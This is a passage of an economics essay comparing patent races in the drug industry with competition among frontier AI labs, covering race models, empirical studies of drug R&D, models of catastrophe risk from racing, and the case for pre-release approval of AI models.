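The company that breaks the agreement gains $0.35 billion, and its rival loses $0.63 billion. Most of that gain is a better chance at a prize that the rival might otherwise have won. Economists call the part of an innovator's gain that is merely taken from rivals "business stealing". It leads firms to spend too much, because each one ignores its rival's loss.

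Firms also ignore benefits they aren't paid for, such as patients' savings once generics arrive. These benefits are called the unappropriated surplus. Ignoring them leads firms to spend too little, because they would work faster if they received the full value of the discovery.

In the two-company race, these effects balance if the discovery is worth about $28.5 billion to society, including the companies. The companies spend too much if it is worth less than that and too little if it is worth more. Each company should spend $305 million if the discovery is worth only the $10 billion prize, and $2 billion, nearly twice what it spends in the race, if the discovery is worth $50 billion.

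The race is therefore too fast only if the winner captures more than about 35% of the discovery's value. This share, called appropriability, matters as much as how intense the rivalry is. Even an intense race can produce too little research if most of the benefit goes to users.

### What happens when more firms enter

The balance changes with the number of firms, as the table shows for the same prize and research costs.

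| Firms | Spending per firm each year | Average time to discovery | Value to each firm | Race is too fast if discovery is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 billion | 5.0 years | $5.00 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 2 | $1.06 billion | 1.7 years | $2.71 billion | $28.5 billion |
| 3 | $1.35 billion | 1.0 year | $1.78 billion | $48.7 billion |
| 4 | $1.51 billion | 0.7 years | $1.32 billion | $69.0 billion |
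| 5 | $1.60 billion | 0.6 years | $1.05 billion | $89.1 billion |

A firm with no rival never spends more than is best for society. With five firms, the race is too fast unless society gains about nine times as much from the discovery as the winner does.

Too many firms may also enter a race. If it cost $1 billion to set up a laboratory, five firms would enter, because the fifth could expect $1.05 billion. But if the firms could decide together, they would open only two laboratories, since each additional one would add less to their combined value than it cost. Loury similarly concluded that free entry brings in too many firms when small laboratories are inefficient. He assumed that society values the discovery at what the winner earns, so his conclusion is weaker if society gains much more than that.

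Economic models of patent races differ on whether each firm spends more when it has more rivals. In Loury's model, a firm pays for its whole research program at the start. More rivals make it less likely to win, so it commits less money. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm pays year by year and stops when anyone succeeds. More rivals also shorten the time it has to pay, so it can afford to spend faster. In both models, the first discovery comes sooner when more firms compete. Drug companies can stop a trial program when a rival wins, as in Lee and Wilde's model, but an AI lab that has signed a long computing contract is closer to the firm in Loury's.

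Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can make innovation faster than is socially optimal, while competition in selling existing products slows it down. They also found that firms can do their research too fast while taking too few risks.

In Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, the market does too little research, and the amount doesn't depend on the number of firms. In the simplest case, each firm can run several projects and earns a profit only if no other firm succeeds. An extra project then adds to a firm's profit only if all the other projects fail, whoever owns them. The models in this section differ in their assumptions about what a winner earns and what happens when two firms succeed, so none of them settles whether competition leads to too much research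 in a particular industry.

### Leaders and followers

In the basic model, a firm can't build a lead through past spending. A firm that has spent $1 billion a year for five years has the same chance of success next year as one that starts today and spends at the same rate. Jennifer Reinganum called such models static, because each firm picks one level of spending and never adjusts it.

Research experience usually does accumulate, and this can deter rivals from entering a race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied a discovery that would be profitable for one firm to pursue but not for two. If a firm's chance of success grows with experience, the firm that starts first keeps its advantage as long as it keeps working. The leader would therefore reach the point where it was worth continuing against a rival before the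 follower did. The follower can foresee that it would quit first, so it never enters, even if the leader's head start is tiny.

The result changes if a follower can overtake the leader, which the economists call leapfrogging. The follower might make a breakthrough in an early stage of research and jump ahead, or catch up before the leader notices. In one of their models, firms see each other's progress only after a delay. They can advance at a normal speed of one step per period or sprint at two steps for more than twice the cost.

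Suppose the prize is $10 billion, a normal step costs $0.8 billion, and a sprint, which covers two steps in one period, costs $2 billion. If two firms are level with four steps to go, both sprint for two periods. Together they spend $8 billion, so each can expect to gain only $1 billion. If one firm is two steps ahead, its rival gives up, and the leader covers the last four steps at normal speed and earns $6.8 billion.

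The outcome is less certain when the gap is a single step. If the leader is one step from the finish, it sprints 60% of the time so that the follower can't count on catching up, and the follower gives up 76% of the time. As the delay in seeing the rival's progress shrinks, a follower gives up however small the gap is, so better information about rivals can reduce competition.

In articles from 1985 and 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers also studied races in which firms respond to each other's progress. In their 1987 model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes this as the discouragement of laggards.

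A larger prize keeps both firms researching at full speed for longer. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that this can make society worse off, because much of the extra spending duplicates the rival's work. Whether society is worse off depends on how much users gain from getting the discovery earlier. If a rival drops out, the leader slows down, which saves money but delays the discovery.

### Firms that already have a product

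Patent races are often between a dominant company and a newcomer. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that the dominant company, or incumbent, has more to lose. Suppose a monopolist makes $10 billion from a market, and each firm would make $3 billion if a newcomer patented a substitute. The patent is worth $3 billion to the newcomer but $7 billion to the monopolist, which would lose that much profit without it. The monopolist will therefore outspend the newcomer, and it may patent the substitute only to keep it off the market.

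Reinganum's 1983 article *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* reached the opposite conclusion for discoveries that have uncertain timing and make the old product obsolete. An incumbent that makes the discovery early loses the old product's profits sooner, while a newcomer has no such profits to lose. Suppose one of the two companies in the basic example already earns $500 million a year from an old product that the discovery will make worthless. That company then spends about $850 million a year on research, less than its rival's $1.02 billion.

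The two models differ in what extra research spending does. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, someone is certain to get the patent, and the incumbent's spending only determines who. In Reinganum's, the incumbent's spending also makes its old product lose its value sooner. An incumbent is more likely to hold back if it could otherwise keep its old profits for years, but it has little reason to wait if a rival is about to take them.

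A drug company's incentive to replace its own best-selling drug depends on how much patent life the drug has left. The company loses a lot by replacing a drug with ten years left, but very little by replacing one that faces cheap generics next year.

### Quality ladders

A patent race ends when someone wins, but many industries hold one race after another. Each winner's product is better than the last, and it earns money until the next one replaces it. Economists call this a quality ladder. The prize is no longer a fixed sum, because it depends on how soon the next winner arrives. If a product earns *π* a year and someone replaces it at a yearly rate *H*, it is worth

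*V* = *π* ÷ (*r* + *H*).

A product that earns $1 billion a year forever is worth $10 billion at a 10% discount rate, the same as the prize in the basic example. Now suppose the product is one step on a ladder, and two new challengers compete for each improvement. They know the winner will be replaced in the same way, so with the same research costs, the prize settles at $3.25 billion. Each challenger spends about $134 million a year instead of $1.06 billion, and a winner keeps its position for 4.8 years on average. Faster progress makes each success less valuable, which limits how fast firms want to innovate.

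Business stealing is stronger on a quality ladder, where each new product replaces the last. If a new product earns $1.2 billion a year and replaces one that earned $1 billion, the winner gains $1.2 billion but adds only $0.2 billion to the industry's profits. But later firms can build on each improvement without paying for it, and users also gain, so firms could still do too little research overall.

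### When firms choose how much to escalate

The basic model takes the number of competitors as given. In *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (edited by Sussex and Marchant, 1999), John Sutton of the London School of Economics offers an explanation for why research-heavy industries differ so much in the number of firms they support.

In an industry with many small firms, one of them can try to win a large share by spending far more on research than the others. If this works, the others have to match its spending or lose their customers, and only a few survive. Research spending is a sunk cost whose size firms choose. A larger market doesn't necessarily make room for more firms, because the leaders may respond by spending more on research.

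Sutton derived a minimum market share for the largest firm. Suppose a firm that spends *K* times as much on research as any rival always earns a gross profit, before research costs, of at least a share *s* of the market's sales, no matter how many smaller rivals it has. The largest firm's market share then can't stay below *s* ÷ *K*. For example, if spending five times as much always brings a gross profit worth half of the market's sales, the largest firm will have at least 10% of the market. If many small firms can reduce the big spender's profit to zero, there is no such minimum.

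How far firms escalate research spending depends on how much research improves the product and how many customers will switch to a better one. Sutton's example of strong escalation is large passenger jets. Airlines mostly care about the cost of carrying a passenger, so a better jet can take customers from every competitor. Drugs are at the other end of his scale, because a better ulcer drug won't attract people who need aspirin. In the 1990s, even the largest drug companies had only about 3% to 6% of world sales each.

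Drug research may also give big spenders less of an advantage within a single class of drugs. Sutton compares drug research to buying lottery tickets. A firm with ten tickets has a 50% chance of winning against ten rivals with one ticket each, but only a 9% chance against a hundred such rivals. To check whether past success helps, he looked at the 50 top-selling drugs in 1960, 1973 and 1986, and found 26 cases in which a new best seller appeared in a chemical family that already had one. In 19 of them, the new drug came from a company without a top-50 drug in that family 13 years earlier. Three of the other seven were tetracycline antibiotics, which he considers a special case.

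Marketing spending can escalate too. SmithKline launched the ulcer drug Tagamet in the 1970s, and it became the world's best-selling drug within five years. Glaxo developed a rival, Zantac, in about half the usual time by running research steps in parallel. When Zantac reached the United States in 1983, company representatives spent 150,000 minutes a month talking to doctors about it, and SmithKline raised its time on Tagamet from 100,000 minutes to about the same level. Zantac still overtook Tagamet in 1987. Sutton thinks such spending has a ceiling, because after several visits doctors have heard all they need to.

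### Do drug companies race?

The best-known test of patent-race models is Cockburn and Henderson's *Racing to Invest* (1994). It uses confidential data on 20 years of spending by individual research programs at ten large drug companies, which did about a quarter of the industry's research worldwide. If companies were racing, each should have increased its spending on a class of drugs when its rivals did. One company's success should also have left fewer discoveries for the others.

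Neither pattern appeared. In Sussex and Marchant's book, Cockburn explains that the best predictor of a program's spending was its spending the year before. The company's sales of similar drugs had a small effect, and rivals' spending had almost none. The economists also identified the 100 most cited life-science papers each year as discoveries that might start a race. They controlled for these discoveries so that two companies responding to the same one would not appear to be responding to each other.

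Cockburn and Henderson measured drug companies' productivity as important patents per research dollar. They found that a company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive. They interpret this as a spillover, meaning that companies learn from each other's research. If so, a second company working on the same problem is not just duplicating work.

Cockburn cautions that the data cover the search for compounds but not clinical trials, where rivals may behave differently, and that ten companies are a small sample. Cockburn also notes that the companies' spending could fail to move together because those far behind have given up, as in the models of leaders and followers. The results therefore rule out only the simplest kind of race.

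Drug development looks more like a race in its later stages. *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004) examined 72 classes of drugs that work in the same way or have a similar structure. The median time between the first and second approval in a class fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s. For classes that began in the late 1990s, 67% of the later drugs had started Phase 3 trials before the FDA approved the first one, compared with 3% in the 1960s. The companies can't have been copying a drug they had already seen succeed, so DiMasi and Paquette conclude that development races describe the industry better than imitation does.

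DiMasi and Paquette's figures show that companies work on similar drugs at the same time, but not that one company speeds up because another does. Several may have read the same scientific paper. This evidence fits with Cockburn and Henderson's if companies start from the same discovery, keep fairly steady research budgets and then try to reach the market early. DiMasi and Paquette also found that about a third of the later drugs received a priority rating from the FDA, so later drugs were not always minor additions.

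Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied what companies do when a rival's drug fails. He followed drugs in Phase 2 trials between 1997 and 2014 and compared the rates at which companies abandoned them before and after news of a competitor's failure. In the basic race model, a company should be less likely to quit after a rival drops out, because staying in the race becomes more valuable. In the two-company example, that value rises from $2.71 billion to $5 billion.

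| Failed rival drug | Effect on the rate at which companies abandon their own drug |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubles |
| Different disease, same technology | 18% higher |
| Same disease, different technology | No effect on average |

Companies mostly took a rival's failure as a sign that the technology might not work, and this outweighed the benefit of having one fewer competitor. When a rival using a different technology failed, companies became less likely to quit only if there was little competition. Krieger estimates that learning from these failures shifted more than $2 billion of research spending.

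One objection is that two drugs with the same technology could fail separately for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger repeated his analysis for drugs that were less likely to have failed anyway, and the results held. He also found signs that companies are more willing to take on risky projects when others are testing the same technology. A rival's trial is an extra experiment that someone else pays for, which may explain why companies crowd into the same area even though they must share the market.

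Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, found that unusual drug candidates are more likely to inspire successful drugs later than candidates that resemble existing drugs. A company doesn't receive all of that benefit, and familiar candidates are easier to evaluate, so companies have reason to choose them. They may therefore spend too much on drugs like their rivals' and too little on new ideas, even if their total spending is about right.

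### Which model fits frontier labs

A quality ladder describes competition between frontier labs better than a race for one permanent prize, because several labs sell models at the same time and each new version loses most of its market share within a year. The steps of this ladder are only weeks or months apart. Under the ladder formula, with a 10% discount rate and no market growth, a drug with 13 years of exclusivity is worth about seven years of profit. A model version that loses 96% of its earning power a year is worth less than four months of profit.

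A lab's technical lead fades more slowly than the value of any one version. If the lab's profits shrank by 0.6 log points a year, in line with that lead, the lead would be worth about 17 months of profit. This is much less than a patent is worth, but it means that labs are competing to be in a position to win the next few races as well as to win the current one.

Labs also have little reason to protect their old products when the steps on the ladder are this short. The incumbent in Reinganum's model holds back on research because a new product would end its existing profits sooner. A lab that delays a new model, however, will probably lose those profits to a rival's release within weeks. Anthropic, for example, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was still by far the best-selling model on OpenRouter.

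Each AI lab can see much of what its rivals have achieved by testing their models and reading comparisons published by independent organizations. It sees much less of what they are training, so it learns of their progress late, as firms do in Fudenberg and colleagues' step-by-step race. In that model, firms that are close together compete intensely, while a firm that falls far enough behind should give up.

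Followers in AI have more reason to continue than followers in that model, because they can use what the leaders have learned, which makes catching up cheaper than leading. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately and none can get ahead. In practice, labs keep many findings private, so they still gain from being first.

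Knowledge also spreads differently in the two industries. Drug companies can learn from each other's failed trials, but AI labs can keep failed training runs secret. Rivals may then repeat the same mistake, a kind of duplication that the companies Krieger studied partly avoided. AI successes, however, spread faster, because any customer can inspect a new model on the day of its release.

Sutton's theory explains why labs keep increasing their spending. General-purpose models compete for many of the same customers, as passenger jets do, whereas a drug company with a better ulcer pill can win only the small market for ulcer drugs. Buyers on OpenRouter strongly prefer the more capable of two models at the same price, so a lab that outspends its rivals can take many of their customers, and the rivals have to respond.

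His theory also suggests a way to test whether only a few labs can survive, which is to see whether many cheaper competitors can reduce the biggest spenders' profits. The evidence so far is mixed. Open models' share of spending on OpenRouter grew during 2026, but closed models still received most of it. Some uses, such as translation, may also turn out to be separate markets, as different diseases are for drugs, and a better general-purpose model would win few customers in them.

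The best-fitting model is thus a quality ladder on which followers can catch up and every lab decides how much to spend on the next step. This matters for judging the spending, because a frontier lab's research takes customers from its rivals but also gives them something to learn from, whereas research in the basic race affects rivals only by reducing their chance of winning.

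## Whether competition makes AI labs spend too much

Economists who count only the gains and losses of AI labs and their customers estimate that competition leads the labs to invest slightly too little in better models. Those who add the risk of a disaster that would hit everyone find that competing labs can move much too fast. Both use models of rivalry based on the patent-race models in the previous section.

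### Counting labs and their customers

When a lab improves its model, it takes profit from its rivals (business stealing) and gives its customers benefits they don't pay for (the unappropriated surplus). Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit rivals lose is about 0.74 times the benefit customers don't pay for. If so, labs have too little reason to improve their models.

Suppose three labs each have 27% of a market and earn $270 million a year. The other 19% of customers use models that sell at about cost (the "outside option" in economics). One lab improves its model by a tenth of a standard deviation, about five weeks of progress at the frontier. If price matters to buyers as much as the labs' pricing implies, customers value the improvement as much as a 15% price cut, which is worth $39.6 million a year to the lab's existing customers.

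The better model also brings in new customers who spend $54 million a year. They come from the other suppliers in proportion to each supplier's size, so the two rival labs lose $40 million of revenue. At a 73% gross margin, that lowers their profit by $29.3 million, which is 0.74 times the customers' gain.

The lab earns an extra $39.6 million in profit. The improvement is worth $49.9 million a year to everyone in the market, after adding the customers' gain and subtracting the rivals' loss. If the research cost $45 million a year, the lab would turn it down, even though the labs and customers together would be better off with it. In Zhang and colleagues' full economic model, customers also use an AI model more when it improves, which raises the lab's own reward. A small improvement is then worth 17% more to society than to the lab.

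The ratio depends only on market shares. If each lab has a share *s* and the outside option has a share *s*₀, it is

(1 − *s*₀ − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*),

or 0.54 ÷ 0.73 in the example. This is the fraction of the lab's new customers who come from rival labs. Buyers' sensitivity to capability cancels out, because it increases the stolen profit and the customers' benefit equally.

The formula always gives a ratio below one when some customers use the outside option. The assumptions about demand and pricing therefore guarantee the conclusion that labs invest too little, and the data affect only the size of the estimated shortfall. Zhang and colleagues also tried gross margins of 40% to 80% and several estimates of buyers' price sensitivity, without assuming that labs set the most profitable prices. The ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.89. At Anthropic's 85% margin, their highest estimate of price sensitivity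 would give 0.94, close to balanced investment.

The simple demand model also assumes that a better model draws customers from its competitors in proportion to their shares. If an improved Claude took customers mostly from GPT and few from cheap open-weight models, business stealing would be a larger part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption within individual applications and found that versions close to a newcomer in capability lost no more than distant ones, though the estimate is imprecise.

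Open-weight models lower the ratio. If they come closer to the frontier, more customers use the outside option, and an improvement takes less profit from rival labs. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the narrowing of the gap with the frontier in their data would raise the outside option's share from 19% to 39% and lower the ratio to 0.51.

The ratio also holds rivals' strategies fixed. Zhang and colleagues relaxed this assumption by simulating two labs that decide each month whether to pay for a new release or keep selling the old version. The table shows yearly releases per lab.

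| Cost of a release, as a share of yearly market revenue | Labs compete | Labs maximize joint profit | Best for labs and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 6 to 12 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3 to 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 to 4 |

Competing labs release more often than a cartel would, because each hopes to take the other's customers. They still release less often than would be best for labs and customers together. The simulation showed no stable pattern at costs between 1% and 3%.

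None of these calculations includes harm to people outside the market, and a very small risk of such harm could reverse the result. In the example, the benefit the lab ignores, after subtracting its rivals' losses, equals 3.8% of its revenue. At Anthropic's current revenue of $68 billion a year, that would be about $2.6 billion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so $2.6 billion is the value of 260 lives. A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that killed every American would be a larger expected loss.

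This rough calculation assumes that all of Anthropic's customers behave like those on OpenRouter and that the improvement keeps its value for a year. It leaves out lives that better AI might save. But the margin is so small that the answer depends mainly on whether faster research adds any risk of a large disaster.

### A danger that all labs share

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem. It was first a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

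Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. But each of the *n* teams already has a chance of 1 in *n* of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the two effects are equal, which gives

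*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*).

If *μ* is at least *e* × *n*, the formula reaches its limit of 1 and the race does no harm. Skill then matters so much, or the teams care so little about who wins, that cutting safety isn't worthwhile. The table gives the risk of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, which means that a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
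|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

With five teams that know nothing, halving *e* lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

Gan models a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, so with three labs, each bears only a third of the industry's expected loss from the risk its own speed adds. A lab that finishes first also has a better chance of leading the market.

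Slowing down gives safety research more time, so each extra month can lower the total risk. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative risk by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A rule that bound every lab to the same pace, chosen to maximize their joint value, would accept a delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

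| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If just one of three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%.

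These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts for real labs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set *κ* so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their computing on research. The 69 months depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk.

Gan also tried a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing labs still moved much faster than under a common rule, but the rule lowered the risk by only 21 percentage points, to about 4%. When the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes labs choose the assumed 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of the chance of catastrophe of 5% to 10%, though the surveys don't cover a rapid race of this kind.

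The common rule maximizes the labs' own value, so it doesn't necessarily set the best pace for society. Counting customers' benefits from earlier AI would favor a faster pace, and counting deaths outside the labs would favor a slower one. Gan's result shows that labs may move faster than is good even for themselves.

### When racing does little harm

In these models, racing does no extra harm if slowing down doesn't make AI safer. In Gan's model, some of the risk comes from training more capable systems and some from having dangerous systems around. If safety research made no progress during the extra months, a slower pace would only prolong the danger, and even a rule common to all the labs would not slow them down.

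Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two labs that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is no risk as long as the most capable model stays within what safety research can handle, so racing up to that point is harmless. Beyond it, the outcome depends on the danger. Let *α* be the rate at which a lab's own capability raises its profit, *β* the rate at which a rival's capability lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the labs' top speed. The labs always race if the risk of disaster per unit of time is below

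(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*).

Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. Between the two limits, the labs may do either. For example, if *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half the labs' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between 0.5 and 1, both labs would earn more by slowing down, but each does so only if it expects the other to follow. Below 0.5, both labs earn more by racing, so competition doesn't lead them to an outcome they would rather avoid. Neither lab counts harm to anyone else, so a risk low enough for the labs may still be too high for the public.

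Some lab leaders have described a problem like the one in the middle range. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei both said they would prefer a slower pace if their competitors slowed too, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. A lab risks little by saying this, so it is weak evidence of what the labs would do.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a lab that stops can't start again, and that the danger comes from developing AI rather than using it. If labs see immediately when a rival stops, competition can make them develop the technology too far, but only by a limited amount. In one example, a lab with no serious rival would stop at a technology level of 0.51, and competing labs would stop at 0.59 at the latest. But if labs are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or each doubts that the other would ever stop, both may continue until disaster.

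This contradicts the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. There, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, so a team that learns its rival is close behind cuts its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a lab that slows down can see whether its rival does the same. Their assumption seems closer to the real industry, where labs release new models every few weeks, although labs can still hide what they are training.

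*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, building human-level AI has a positive expected value for firms if the market is small enough. Above a critical market size, they race even though the expected value is negative, because each would still rather win than lose.

### Why drug races are less dangerous to others

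A drug company can't overtake a rival by skipping safety trials, because it must show the regulator that its drug is safe and works before selling it. Those trials take much of the research budget. Companies still race within this system, often by testing similar drugs at the same time. If that makes them spend too much, most of the loss is money, though some patients also take part in trials that add little knowledge.

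The harm from a bad drug also falls mainly on the people who take it. mxschons finds little or no history of drugs harming anyone else, partly because doctors control who gets them. This is slightly too strong, since thalidomide harmed the children of women who took it, and overuse of antibiotics breeds bacteria that infect people who never took them. But even these harms are far less severe than the catastrophe in Gan's model, which destroys every lab.

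Drug companies share some risk. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks, and sales of Pfizer's Celebrex, a similar drug, fell by roughly half the next year. Pfizer could absorb the loss because it sold many other drugs.

One of the main worries about AI is that people could use it to harm others, and drug trials aren't designed to test for that kind of misuse. mxschons notes that a 2010 US National Research Council report considered a related task, predicting how dangerous an engineered germ would be, and found that it couldn't be done reliably enough for regulation.

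### What labs must do before releasing a model

In December 2026, no US federal law required a lab to prove a model safe or get permission before releasing it. The review that President Trump set up in June is voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed on September 29. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

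The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on what their models can do, a team that makes sure those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and doesn't require the companies to publish the audits.

In October a federal task force told labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The news site Semafor calls the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

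Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a lab to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, as a drug company must before selling a drug.

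### Would an approval requirement slow the race?

An approval requirement would remove one reason to cut corners. If a regulator required every team in the *Racing to the Precipice* model to take full precautions, the most skilled team would win and none would fall behind by being careful. Drug approval partly works this way, since every company has to run trials.

A safety requirement doesn't necessarily slow development. In Gan's model, only the differences between labs' finishing dates affect who wins. If every lab had to spend the same three months on testing, a lab that finished training a month early would still be a month ahead. Gan also calculated that if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing on safety research instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75%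 to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited the labs' speed.

A regulator could do more by limiting risk directly. In the AI Futures Project's example, independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group judges that this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan takes that figure as an input, so it isn't independent evidence that the system would work.

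Drug approval protects the public because a drug can do little harm while it sits in a company's warehouse. A dangerous AI model might cause harm while the lab is still training or testing it, so a check before release could come too late.

A check before release could also make secret races worse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay between developing and releasing a model lets a lab build a bigger lead before its rival notices, which can make an agreement to slow down impossible to keep. A regulator could avoid this by requiring labs to report, when testing begins, what they have trained.

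The most common objection to testing is its cost. mxschons estimates that a reliable test against well-funded attackers would cost $3 billion. Anthropic releases a model about every eight weeks, so testing each one would cost $19.5 billion a year, as much as the company currently spends on research and development. Testing only models that are much more capable than earlier ones would cost far less.

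Tests of amateur attackers would also be cheaper. mxschons suggests 300,000 attempts at up to $1,000 each, or at most $300 million. He points out that players of Gandalf, an online game about tricking a chatbot, have already made over a million attempts.

Delay is a bigger problem for models than for drugs. The FDA aims to complete a standard review within ten months of accepting an application, and a typical frontier model loses most of its revenue share sooner than that. If every lab had to wait equally long, each could still sell its model before newer ones replaced it, and the delay would mostly hurt customers. But an American requirement wouldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing open-weight models, which lag the best closed models by about four months. A ten-month review would let them overtake the American labs, at least in other countries.

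Approval rules could also protect the largest labs from smaller competitors. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz that government action could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

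In some models, simply having fewer labs improves safety. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% with three labs to 53% with two, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can improve welfare. But two labs would probably charge customers more than three, and neither model accounts for this. Critics are right that approval rules would benefit the leading labs, but that doesn't show the rules would make the public worse off.

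The hardest objection is that nobody agrees on what developers should have to show about an AI model. A drug trial measures an endpoint, a result chosen in advance, such as how long patients survive. The FDA can weigh that benefit against side effects in the same group of patients, and may accept severe side effects from a drug for a fatal disease. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and the people who benefit from it may not be the people it harms. A model that passes one test may also fail when a more skilled person tries to misuse it, and repeating the test with less skilled testers wouldn't reveal that.

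mxschons would narrow the uses that developers may sell a model for, as the FDA does with drugs. That would make testing easier, but it would remove much of what customers pay for in a general-purpose model. A more practical starting point would be to require approval only for specific dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, where testers could agree in advance on what counts as a failure.
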